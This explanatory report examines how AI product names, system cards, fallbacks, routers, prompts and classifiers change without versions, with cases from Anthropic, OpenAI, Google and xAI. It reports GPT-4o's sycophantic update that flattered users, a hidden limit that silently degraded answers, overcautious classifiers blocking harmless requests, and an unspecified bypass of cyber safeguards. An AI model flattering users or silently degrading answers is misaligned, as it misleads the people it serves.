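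### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra follows much the same pattern in its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

| Tests in the Astra card | Parts added around the model |
|---|---|
| Difficult requests drawn from real use | None; system-level safeguards off |
| Conversations with hidden signs of self-harm or violence | Tested also with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations |
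| Users under 18 | Protections for minors in place |
| Requests to agents | Connected plugins in some chats |
| Jailbreaks | None; production safeguards off |

OpenAI writes that its jailbreak results measure one layer of its protection, and that additional safeguards in production, such as classifiers, make the model much harder to misuse. For minors, it tested more of the system and says so. The Astra card is easier to follow than Anthropic's in these tests because they involve only one product name. Its numbers aren't necessarily closer to what users experience, though, because OpenAI built these test sets around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

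When OpenAI compares a new model with ones it has already launched, the scores for the older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. The GPT-5.6 Sol row in the Astra card may therefore describe a different version of Sol from the one in Sol's own card. Anthropic's figures for older models also change between cards, which it attributes to routine updates of its tests. Readers therefore can't safely compare scores from an older and a newer card, whether the cards are OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

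Google DeepMind still uses the original term, "model card". Its index page, *Model cards*, describes the cards as overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated", and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says they provide essential information on Gemini models, including limitations, mitigations and safety performance. The cards describe the model even when several products use it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists six channels, including the Gemini app, a programming tool and the API, and points to each channel's own documentation. It also refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, on which the new model is based, for details of training data processing, hardware and software. A reader who wants full information on one of these products therefore needs at least the two cards and that product's documentation.

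### The parts that stay vague

Anthropic posts updates to the core prompts of claude.ai and its mobile apps on a page separate from the card, *System Prompts*. The safety figures come from a "near-final" version of the claude.ai prompt, so matching a figure to a published prompt requires comparing dates and allowing for last-minute edits. The page's description mentions only the website and the apps, but Anthropic ran its malicious coding tests with the Claude Code prompt.

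The cards describe classifiers but don't give their version numbers. In Anthropic's account, a probe first reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and screens all traffic for signs of cyber activity. A separate trained model then examines whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block. This explains the mechanism but doesn't identify the probe, the trained model or the thresholds in force on launch day. Anthropic has to specify "Fable 5 at launch" when comparing it with Fable 5.1, because the name Fable 5 doesn't specify the state of the classifiers. OpenAI's passages on harmful requests and jailbreaks likewise mention classifiers and safety context without giving versions for them.

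Anthropic gives the fallback rule only in outline. Blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, and blocked requests about biology or AI research go to Opus 5. The cyber rule holds "on most interfaces", so customers have to check whether theirs is included. The description of the coding tests mentions the standard Claude Code toolset but doesn't list the tools. A researcher repeating the tests a year later would have trouble reconstructing the configuration.

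### Revisions after launch

All three companies allow for changes to a published card, but in different ways. OpenAI keeps a dated log at the top of the card. In the four weeks after Astra's launch on September 3, 2026, OpenAI rewrote passages on alignment, corrected a set of health scores that it had produced with a misconfigured test, and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On September 29 it added another appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The agents are a new product on an existing model, so in this case OpenAI extended its documentation because the system had changed. No log entry concerns an edit to a system prompt or a classifier, and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI made no such edits that month or doesn't record them there.

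Anthropic also publishes change logs, mostly for small errors. In April 2026, a day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation attributed to that model that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. The log for Fable 5 includes a more significant change. Anthropic had described a safeguard against certain uses of the model for AI development, and within two days of the launch it replaced the description because the safeguard now sent such requests to an Opus model. It also deleted a footnote about how models behaved under the earlier version of the safeguard. The product customers used on June 11 therefore differed from the one in the original card, although its name and weights were the same.

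Google DeepMind says that it may update a card "as the model is improved or revised". This wording allows a model to change while keeping the same name. Google's index gives most cards a single date, labelled "updated". Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's card has this label, though the date falls in the month the card was published. The index alone doesn't show whether or how Google changed a card after its launch.

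Some errors in system cards surface only in a later card. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the security company Gray Swan found it had mislabeled some of the prompt injection results in earlier cards. Gray Swan had meant to test the Claude 5 models with extended reasoning off, but a change in the API's default had turned reasoning on whenever a tester left the setting blank. Neither the weights nor the test had changed, but this one default led the published cards to give the wrong configuration, and specialists missed the error at the time.

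### Does the label fit?

The name "system card" fits only part of these documents. It fits Anthropic's prompt injection tests and fallback audit, and OpenAI's tests with protections for minors in place. Tests of the model alone could not have shown that Fable 5.1's fallback makes it slightly less aligned. Anthropic's other risk and safety tests, and OpenAI's tests on harmful requests and jailbreaks, mostly cover the model, either alone or with one or two parts added, so they belong in a model card by the NTIA's description.

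Neither Anthropic nor Google tries to trace a request through the product to the answer, as Meta did for Instagram. Anthropic comes closest in its section on cyber safeguards, which a reader could combine with the footnotes on fallback to work out part of the path. Google calls its document a model card, so readers have less reason to expect a description of the whole product.

A wrong label matters when people read a summary without the test conditions. In the executive summary of the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that, of the models it evaluated as agents, this one refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Anyone who takes "system card" literally will read that as a finding about the product, but Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

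## What does a product name refer to when weights, safeguards and routing are combined?

In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had released several sets of weights under one name, GPT-5. In both cases, customers could not tell from the name alone which model would answer a question. Within days of launch, both companies also began changing how their products handled requests, without changing the names.

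### One set of weights, two names

As with the 5.1 versions, Fable 5 is the public product, while Mythos 5 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. The first of these customers were the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend critical software. Anthropic's launch post named three areas that Fable 5's new classifiers cover.

The cybersecurity classifiers screen for requests to exploit software flaws and other offensive tasks. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow group of requests about biological weapons, but after its models became better at real scientific work, its biology and chemistry classifiers flagged most requests in the two subjects. The third group screens for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic feared that a competitor would release the copied abilities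 without similar safeguards.

Flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8, so "Fable 5" is really the name of a policy over two models.

Anthropic deliberately made this policy overcautious. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers also stop many requests that are probably harmless. The shop owner's question about a security flaw might well be one of them. Opus 4.8 would then answer her, with a notice that another model had written the answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch led to a downgrade to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

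Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95 percent of Fable sessions, and the company described Fable 5's performance in those sessions as effectively the same as Mythos 5's. A session can contain many requests, so this figure doesn't give the share of answers that came from Opus 4.8. It is also an average over all users. A novelist might never trigger a classifier, while a biologist at launch would have received most answers in her own field from Opus 4.8.

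What happens to a flagged request also depends on how the customer reaches Fable 5. In its revised system card, Anthropic describes three arrangements. Its own apps switch to the most recent Opus model and notify the user. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, and developers who want a fallback must program one or opt in. In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback is always on. Two developers using Fable 5 through the API can therefore have different products, one that passes some requests to Opus 4.8 and one that blocks them.

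In its launch post, Anthropic uses both names for the same configuration. The company planned a program to give selected biology researchers the model with the cyber safeguards on but without the biology and chemistry safeguards. It calls this configuration Fable 5 with some safeguards removed in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. Anthropic had only two names for at least three configurations of the same weights that were in use or planned.

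### The hidden limit on AI development requests

Anthropic promised to inform users of fallbacks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It had also built a fourth measure for requests it judged to be aimed at developing frontier AI models, such as designing the chips or software for very large training runs. This measure worked differently, and Anthropic did not list it with the others in the launch post but disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page system card.

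The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the original passage. Fable 5 would keep answering such requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness and give the user no sign of it. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

Anthropic said it might do this, for example, by modifying the prompt, by applying a steering vector (which shifts the numbers inside the model as it runs to push its behavior in a chosen direction), or by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the family of methods that includes LoRA adapters). Sun and colleagues count an adapter as part of the model, so by their definition a request that Anthropic served with one would have reached a slightly different model from the one in the launch post. The claim that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same weights would then have been false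 for that request, and no user could have detected the difference.

Press summaries tended to conflate the visible fallbacks with the hidden limit. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, opens by stating that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security or biology and degrades its responses about building advanced AI. Both claims are misleading. Users of Anthropic's apps did get responses about security and biology, from Opus 4.8 and with a notice, and the degradation had already ended, as the article reports further down.

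Critics objected mostly to the secrecy. Understanding AI quotes Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, as calling the measure "shockingly hostile". It also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned. Others warned that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably or use it for research in the public interest. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to protect Anthropic's own goals. The Batch opposed the restriction even with a notice, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write software that competes with Microsoft's.

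Anthropic argued that some restriction was needed because other developers might use Claude to build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already barred using Claude to develop competing models, but some developers would ignore them. Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the restriction, in a developer-account statement that Zvi quotes in full in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which Anthropic said let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

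Anthropic announced the reversal in the same statement, late on Wednesday, June 10, a day after the launch. It wrote that hiding the safeguard "was the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. From that week, requests flagged as frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 in the apps, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that this would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

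Anthropic's argument about probing is sound. As Zvi points out, a visible downgrade lets an attacker reliably test which wordings get through, so the provider has to block more widely. But he also argues that the hidden measure would affect far more people than the 0.03 percent suggests, because anyone who got an odd answer to a machine-learning question would wonder whether Anthropic had tampered with it. Nobody outside the company could have checked that figure, because a degraded answer looked like any other.

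The hidden limit made the name "Fable 5" most misleading when researchers measured the model's performance. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on AI development tasks might have recorded a low score and published it as a fact about the model, with no way to know that Anthropic had intervened. With a visible fallback, she can count and report the affected answers.

### Suspension and return

Two days after the reversal, Anthropic withdrew both products for a reason unrelated to the hidden limit. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, on June 12 the government cited national security authorities and ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both products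 for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Anthropic later said the government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic complied but disagreed. It argued that the finding was narrow, that weaker models already on the market could do the same things, and that new releases across the industry would nearly stop if governments recalled products on this basis. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so the public record comes mostly from Anthropic, an interested party.

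The directive also covered Mythos 5, although its cyber safeguards had already been lifted and only vetted partners could use it. The most likely explanation is that the government was worried about what the shared weights could do. Opus 4.8, which responds in place of Fable 5 when a classifier is triggered, stayed available throughout.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day under the same name with a changed safeguard, a new cyber classifier that Anthropic had trained. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic mentions no change to the weights. Mythos 5 also kept its name, but access returned more slowly, starting with a set of US organizations that the government had approved on June 26.

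| Date in 2026 | What "Claude Fable 5" meant |
|---|---|
| June 9 | New weights, visible fallback in three areas, hidden limits on AI development requests |
| Week of June 10 | Anthropic begins replacing the hidden limits with a visible fallback |
| June 12 to 30 | No product |
| July 1 | The same name with a new cyber classifier and more false positives in coding |

Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and June 25, but neither revision covers the new classifier. The card's tests of the cyber safeguards' robustness therefore apply to the June 9 classifiers. A programmer who read the card in July and then had an ordinary debugging request flagged would have been using a product the card did not fully describe.

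### One name, several models

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, as "one unified system". In ChatGPT, the name covered a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a remedy for ChatGPT's long and confusing list of models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions of the two models took over. OpenAI also kept training the router on live signals, including when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how often the answers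 were correct. The rule for choosing a model could therefore change from week to week even if the models stayed the same.

OpenAI used the same name for something different in the API, where developers got direct access to gpt-5-thinking and two smaller versions of it, with no router in between.

In the card, OpenAI mostly assesses the safety of the separate models. It compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, and puts results for the other versions in an appendix. OpenAI did not repeat the safety tests for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs the thinking model with more computation in parallel, because it considered the thinking model's results a good guide.

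On a test of known jailbreaks with prompts about nonviolent crime, the two main models gave unsafe answers at different rates, 0.5 percent for gpt-5-thinking and 6.6 percent for gpt-5-main. As a precaution, OpenAI also treated only the thinking model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which led to extra safeguards. The risk of using a product called GPT-5 therefore depended partly on which model the router picked. To work out the product's rate of unsafe answers, a reader would have needed to know how the router split such prompts between the models.

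The day after GPT-5 launched, Altman wrote that its router, the "autoswitcher", had been out of commission for part of launch day and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Presumably the fast model had been answering questions meant for the thinking model. Anyone who judged GPT-5 on its first day was judging a combination that OpenAI itself considered broken. Altman also announced changes to the decision boundary, the rule that determines which requests go to which model.

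Some early users of GPT-5 had trouble saying what they were reviewing. Zvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* collects their reactions. One wrote that they could not really evaluate GPT-5 because they did not know what it was or how the router worked. Another thought the thinking model was better than o3 and the fast one no better than GPT-4o, and concluded that the router only meant they had to pick the thinking model every time.

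### How OpenAI has labeled routing since

In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on thinking manually. Within days ChatGPT offered three versions of GPT-5, Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*. Auto kept the router, which users could avoid by choosing Fast or Thinking.

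In September 2025 OpenAI began testing routing for a different purpose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post, which Willison also quotes, that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 for a message on a sensitive or emotional subject. The switch lasted only as long as needed, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI sent these messages to a model it considered better suited to them, while Fable 5's fallback sends flagged messages to a less capable model. Anthropic's app also notifies users of the switch without their having to ask.

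In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on the cheapest subscription, who would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. By March 2026, The Decoder reported, the menu offered Instant, Thinking and Pro, and the old Auto function had moved to a settings panel. OpenAI continued to use routing, however, and in mid-2026 administrators of company accounts could make its Auto option use a smaller thinking model for reasoning requests. Two people at different companies who both chose Auto could therefore get different models for the same question.

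At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT menu had an entry for "GPT-6" and a slider for the amount of thinking. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6 Sol as the model for settings from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra, a different model, for Pro. The menu entry does not include the word "Sol". Subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking, a model from the previous generation.

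This is clearer than the 2025 arrangement, because the user sets both the name and the slider, and together they usually identify one model. But the user needs the help page to learn which model that is, and there is still an exception for usage limits. According to the page, when people reach a limit on thinking, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model".

### The two names compared

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5 in ChatGPT at launch |
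|---|---|---|
| What the name fixed | The main model's weights and a general fallback policy | A family of models and a router that OpenAI kept training |
| What the user learned | A notice at each fallback in the apps, a reason for each block on the API, and at first nothing about the hidden limit | Little about which model had answered |
| What the safety report covered | The model without safeguards or the product with them, depending on the test | Mainly the two leading models, each on its own |
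| What a benchmark score meant | The new weights, with Opus 4.8 or a refusal wherever a classifier fired | The thinking model at high effort |

The name Fable 5 specifies more than the name GPT-5 did, because one set of weights writes most of Fable 5's answers. But it doesn't specify the other parts of the product. Anthropic defines the fallback in its apps as the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch. Each new Opus release therefore changes what Fable 5's users receive, even if Fable 5 itself stays the same. OpenAI deliberately left GPT-5's routing rule open to change because it wanted the router to keep learning from use.

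Anthropic's visible fallback is a better way to disclose a change than a help page, because affected users see it when it matters, while a help page reaches only those who look for it. Anthropic's hidden limit was worse than anything OpenAI is known to have done with its router, because Anthropic had decided in advance that users should not find out. Anthropic renounced the hidden limit after about a day.

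Anthropic's Fable 5 card includes safety tests of the whole product, but those results apply only to the combination of parts in use on June 9. OpenAI's safety results for each model stay valid longer because they don't depend on the router, but they don't show how the parts behave together.

Benchmark scores are where the mixture causes the most confusion, and a little arithmetic helps. Suppose a classifier or router sends a share *f* of a benchmark's tasks to a second model. If the first model averages *A* on the tasks it keeps, and the second averages *B* on the tasks it receives, then

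score = (1 − *f*) × *A* + *f* × *B*.

The value of *f* in everyday use is a poor guide to its value in a test. Fable 5 had fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but on a cybersecurity benchmark *f* can be close to 1. This is why Anthropic could publish two quite different cyber results for Fable 5 on the same day, both of them correct but neither a measure of the new weights. In the launch post, it reported that Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks. That test ran the product in a mode that blocks flagged requests, which makes *B* zero. In the system card, it reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because the fallback was on in that test.

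The formula also helps interpret the independent ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", ranked four points ahead of the next model, Opus 4.8. Both entries used Opus 4.8 on the tasks that fell back and should score about the same there, so the whole lead comes from the tasks Fable 5 answered itself. If, say, a fifth of the weighted tasks had fallen back, the new weights would be about five points ahead on the rest (4 divided by 0.8). Artificial Analysis included the fallback in the entry's name, so readers know to make this correction.

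In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI says it evaluated the models at high reasoning effort, which it calls the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. The headline score of 94.6 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high school students, is therefore a ceiling for the product. Users may get worse results when the router sends their questions to the fast model. In OpenAI's system card, the thinking model answered 55 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly without web access, and the fast model answered 46 percent. If the router had split the questions evenly and at random, "GPT-5" would have scored about 50.5 percent, which is not the score of either model.

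## Which parts of an AI product carry a version today, and which change without one?

Most parts of an AI product outside the model have no version number. Providers give developers a fixed identifier for the weights and put dates on some tools. The system prompt, the classifiers, the router and the serving software (the programs that run the model on the provider's machines) can change while that identifier stays the same. Customers often learn of these changes afterwards or not at all.

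| Layer | Public identifier | Record of changes | Can a customer hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, on the API | Release notes and retirement notices | On the API, until retirement |
| System prompt | A date, for the core prompt of Anthropic's chat apps | The published text of that prompt | On the API, by writing one; not in the apps |
| Classifiers | None | Occasional announcements | No |
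| Router and fallback | None for the routing rule | Help pages and announcements | Partly, by calling one model directly |
| Tools and retrieval | Dated names for some tools | Release notes | The tool's format, but not the web pages it finds |
| Sampling and effort | None for the defaults | Release notes for some changes | Yes, where the model accepts explicit values |
| Serving software | OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field | Status notices and post-mortems | No |

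### Snapshots and aliases

Developers specify a model by name in every API request. Some names are snapshots, which should always refer to the same weights. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to different weights. For example, `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` was a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024, and `gpt-3.5-turbo` was an alias for whichever snapshot OpenAI preferred at the time.

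Anthropic's names are easier to misread. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. An updated Sonnet 4.6 would get a new identifier. Anthropic calls the belief that undated names point to the newest version a common misconception, though developers had learned to expect that from its own aliases. According to the 2025 text of its *Models overview*, Anthropic typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release and recommended specific versions for software in production.

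In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, the independent researcher Schmalbach (2026) surveyed what eight AI platforms and serving programs disclosed as of April 29, 2026. According to the survey, Google's documentation makes a similar distinction between "stable" identifiers, which usually don't change, and "latest" names, which switch to each new release with advance notice.

Providers eventually retire model snapshots. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on September 30, 2026, that Sonnet 4.5 would be removed from the API on November 30, giving customers two months to move to another model and repeat their tests.

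A snapshot also doesn't guarantee the same behavior. Anthropic writes that it does not update "the weights or configuration" of an existing identifier, but on the same page it lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic as parts that can change. "Configuration" therefore leaves out much of what shapes an answer. If customers notice a difference on an identifier that had been stable, Anthropic tells them that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. They have to trust the company that the weights haven't changed, because an API returns only the model's output.

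### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who use a chat app usually can't choose a snapshot, so the name in the menu works like an alias. In the best-known case, OpenAI had by April 25, 2025 given ChatGPT users a retrained version of GPT-4o, then the default model, under the same name. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

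OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI first responded late on Sunday, April 27, by updating the system prompt rather than the weights, "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" (quoted in Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026, *Who Controls the Conversation?*). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the new weights with the old prompt, the new weights with an edited prompt, and the old weights again.

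OpenAI also disclosed that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024, and promised to announce future updates even when it expected their effects to be subtle. An announcement helps users, but it doesn't let them stay on the earlier version. Developers who used a dated GPT-4o snapshot on the API could keep using the earlier weights.

### System prompts with dates

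Developers who use the API write their own system prompts and can keep every version, while users of the consumer apps get the provider's prompt. Anthropic publishes dated versions of its core prompt for each model, which show how much can change while the model name stays the same.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page, lists system prompts in English dated July 24, October 30 and November 9. The October version added rules on doses of children's over-the-counter medicines, under which Claude should report what the product's label states and, if it can't find the label, give no number from memory. The November version added rules for helping people decide how to vote, which allow Claude to name a candidate who fits the user's views but not to fill out a ballot. A parent who asked about a dose before and after October 30 could have received different answers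 from the same weights.

The October version also added instructions for conversations with people who may be in a mental health crisis. The prompt had made a large difference in such conversations in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, so safety scores measured with an earlier prompt may not hold for a later one.

Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use unpublished versions. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic also leaves out the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork. He noticed that Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the model could still describe the rules for using it. According to Fable 5.1's reply, the rules came from a separate block of instructions.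 A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

Willison also built a public history of the prompts in Git, a version-control system, so anyone can compare versions. The history shows that Anthropic changed Opus 4's prompt twice and Haiku 4.5's once without giving either model a new version number.

Elon Musk's company xAI publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok in a similar public repository, where each edit has its own identifier. In July 2025, after Grok produced racist posts that xAI blamed on unauthorized prompt changes, xAI edited the prompts several times in quick succession. Neumann and colleagues found that on July 9 xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 12 it added a similar one, and on July 15 it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk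 or xAI. These identifiers are the closest thing to version numbers for a provider's prompt, although outsiders can't verify that the live product used the published text.

### How fast the prompts change

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) measured this turnover. They merged four community collections of system prompts, 407 files from 62 companies. Most of the files are leaks or reconstructions, so they could not confirm their accuracy, completeness or dates. Another 31 came from Anthropic's own archive and are dated from July 2024 to May 2026.

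The researchers put the prompts in order and compared each one with the next, word by word. They counted both the words added and the words removed, so replacing ten words with ten others counts as 20.

| Chain of prompts | Words added or removed per step (mean) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, official (12 releases, 11 steps) | 1,319 |
| Claude Opus, official (9 releases, 8 steps) | 1,424 |
| Claude, leaked | 15,049 |
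| ChatGPT, leaked | 9,632 |
| Grok, leaked | 1,940 |

The official Sonnet prompt grew by an average of 362 words per step, with about 840 words added and 480 removed. These are large edits for prompts that now run to about 3,000 words. But the chain follows the Sonnet line across successive models, so some of these edits came with a new model name.

The leaked Claude chain has more than 11 times the turnover of the official Sonnet chain, probably because leaked files contain varying amounts of material that Anthropic doesn't publish. For five models, Patsakis and colleagues could compare an official prompt with a leaked one. The official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the difference was instructions for tools. A leaked file may include all or only some of these instructions, depending on which features were on and how much text the leaker extracted. If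 one leaked file includes them and the next does not, the comparison shows thousands of words as deleted even if the provider has changed nothing.

The largest change in the leaked chain, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, fits this explanation. It added 16,946 words, 10,262 of them about tools and protocols, and removed 9,959. Patsakis and colleagues therefore treat the leaked chains as evidence that the leak record is unstable, not as histories of the product.

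The official figure, by contrast, probably understates the changes, because it leaves out edits to the unpublished tool instructions. Neither figure measures changes in behavior. Patsakis and colleagues compared only texts, and a short edit can affect behavior more than a long one.

### Classifiers and routers

Classifiers and routers are the hardest layers to track from outside the company. Anthropic announced Fable 5's new cyber classifier in July 2026 because it was explaining the product's return, but customers can't expect an announcement every time a threshold changes. They also can't choose to keep an earlier classifier.

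Customers get a little information when a classifier blocks an API request, because the response can include a category, such as "bio" or "frontier_llm". On September 24, 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for some of these refusals in three categories where it said it measured few false positives. The company evidently tracks error rates by category, but customers see only the category and the charge.

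A classifier can also change an answer without blocking anything. The published prompt for Opus 5 names six reminders, including "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder", that Anthropic may send the model when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. The prompt doesn't reproduce the contents of most of them.

Routers have no version number, but some providers report what the router did. Schmalbach found that Amazon's Bedrock cloud service returns the name of the model its prompt router chose. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returns the name of any fallback model. OpenAI's API returns the service tier that handled the request, which can be slower than the one the customer requested if traffic rises too quickly. None of the eight platforms and serving programs he surveyed provided a complete record of the path a request took. He relied on published documentation,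 so he could have missed undocumented fields.

### Tools, sampling and effort

After the weights, tools have the clearest versions. Anthropic's tool for operating a computer was `computer_20251124`, and its successor is `computer_toolset_20260801`. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, returns an error for the old tool except on Amazon Bedrock, where the old tool still works. Developers who get the error know at once that something has changed.

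Tools can also change without a new name. On October 7, Anthropic announced that the web-fetching tool in its hosted agents would open only addresses that had already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message, to reduce the risk that an agent leaks data. The release notes list no new identifier for the tool. On October 20, Anthropic disclosed that these agents had been following customers' web search settings since October 6 and customers' lists of permitted sites since October 14. Anyone who investigated a change in an agent's search results on October 10 would have found no release note explaining it.

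A dated tool name also doesn't fix the web pages that the tool finds, which can change from one day to the next.

Customers can avoid unexpected changes in behavior by setting sampling and effort values explicitly, but this option is shrinking. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error when a request sets the temperature, and its extended reasoning is on by default. Code that left both settings blank on Haiku 4.5 may still run on the new model but behave differently.

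Sampling, the step in which software picks each token, can also change for models already in use. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that text from Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries its watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the text as AI-generated. All three models had been out for months, and their identifiers stayed the same. Text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the customer changes the temperature or related settings, which suggests that Anthropic adds it during sampling. A watermark need not make answers worse, but it deliberately changes the text customers receive, even when they use a snapshot.

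### What `system_fingerprint` tells a developer

OpenAI gives developers a partial way to detect changes in its serving software. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes how developers can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by setting a seed, a number that makes the random choices in sampling repeatable, and keeping every other setting the same. OpenAI also returns a `system_fingerprint`, a short code for the configuration that served the request. If the code changes, the outputs may differ because OpenAI has changed the configuration.

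The fingerprint changes when the developer alters the request settings or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which OpenAI says may happen a few times a year. It works as a warning but has several gaps.

A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same answer. OpenAI says the chance of a difference is small. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, says some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. It also warns that longer responses are generally less repeatable.

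A different fingerprint doesn't prove that OpenAI has just changed something, either. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports two different fingerprints for `gpt-3.5-turbo` in four trials. The snapshot `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` returned the same two in the same proportions. The most likely explanation is that servers with two configurations were running side by side. Four trials on an old model can't show how common this is, but they show that one model can have more than one fingerprint at a time.

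Unlike a version number, the code also doesn't show which of two configurations is newer or what differs between them. OpenAI's description mentions request settings and server configuration but not moderation, so a matching code may not mean the moderation filters are the same.

### The serving faults of August 2025

Faults in serving software can noticeably worsen a model's answers without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in Claude's answers between August and early September 2025 to three separate faults.

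The first was a routing error that sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected few requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ, 2025).

The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It caused errors when the software chose tokens, so an English question might get an answer containing Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.

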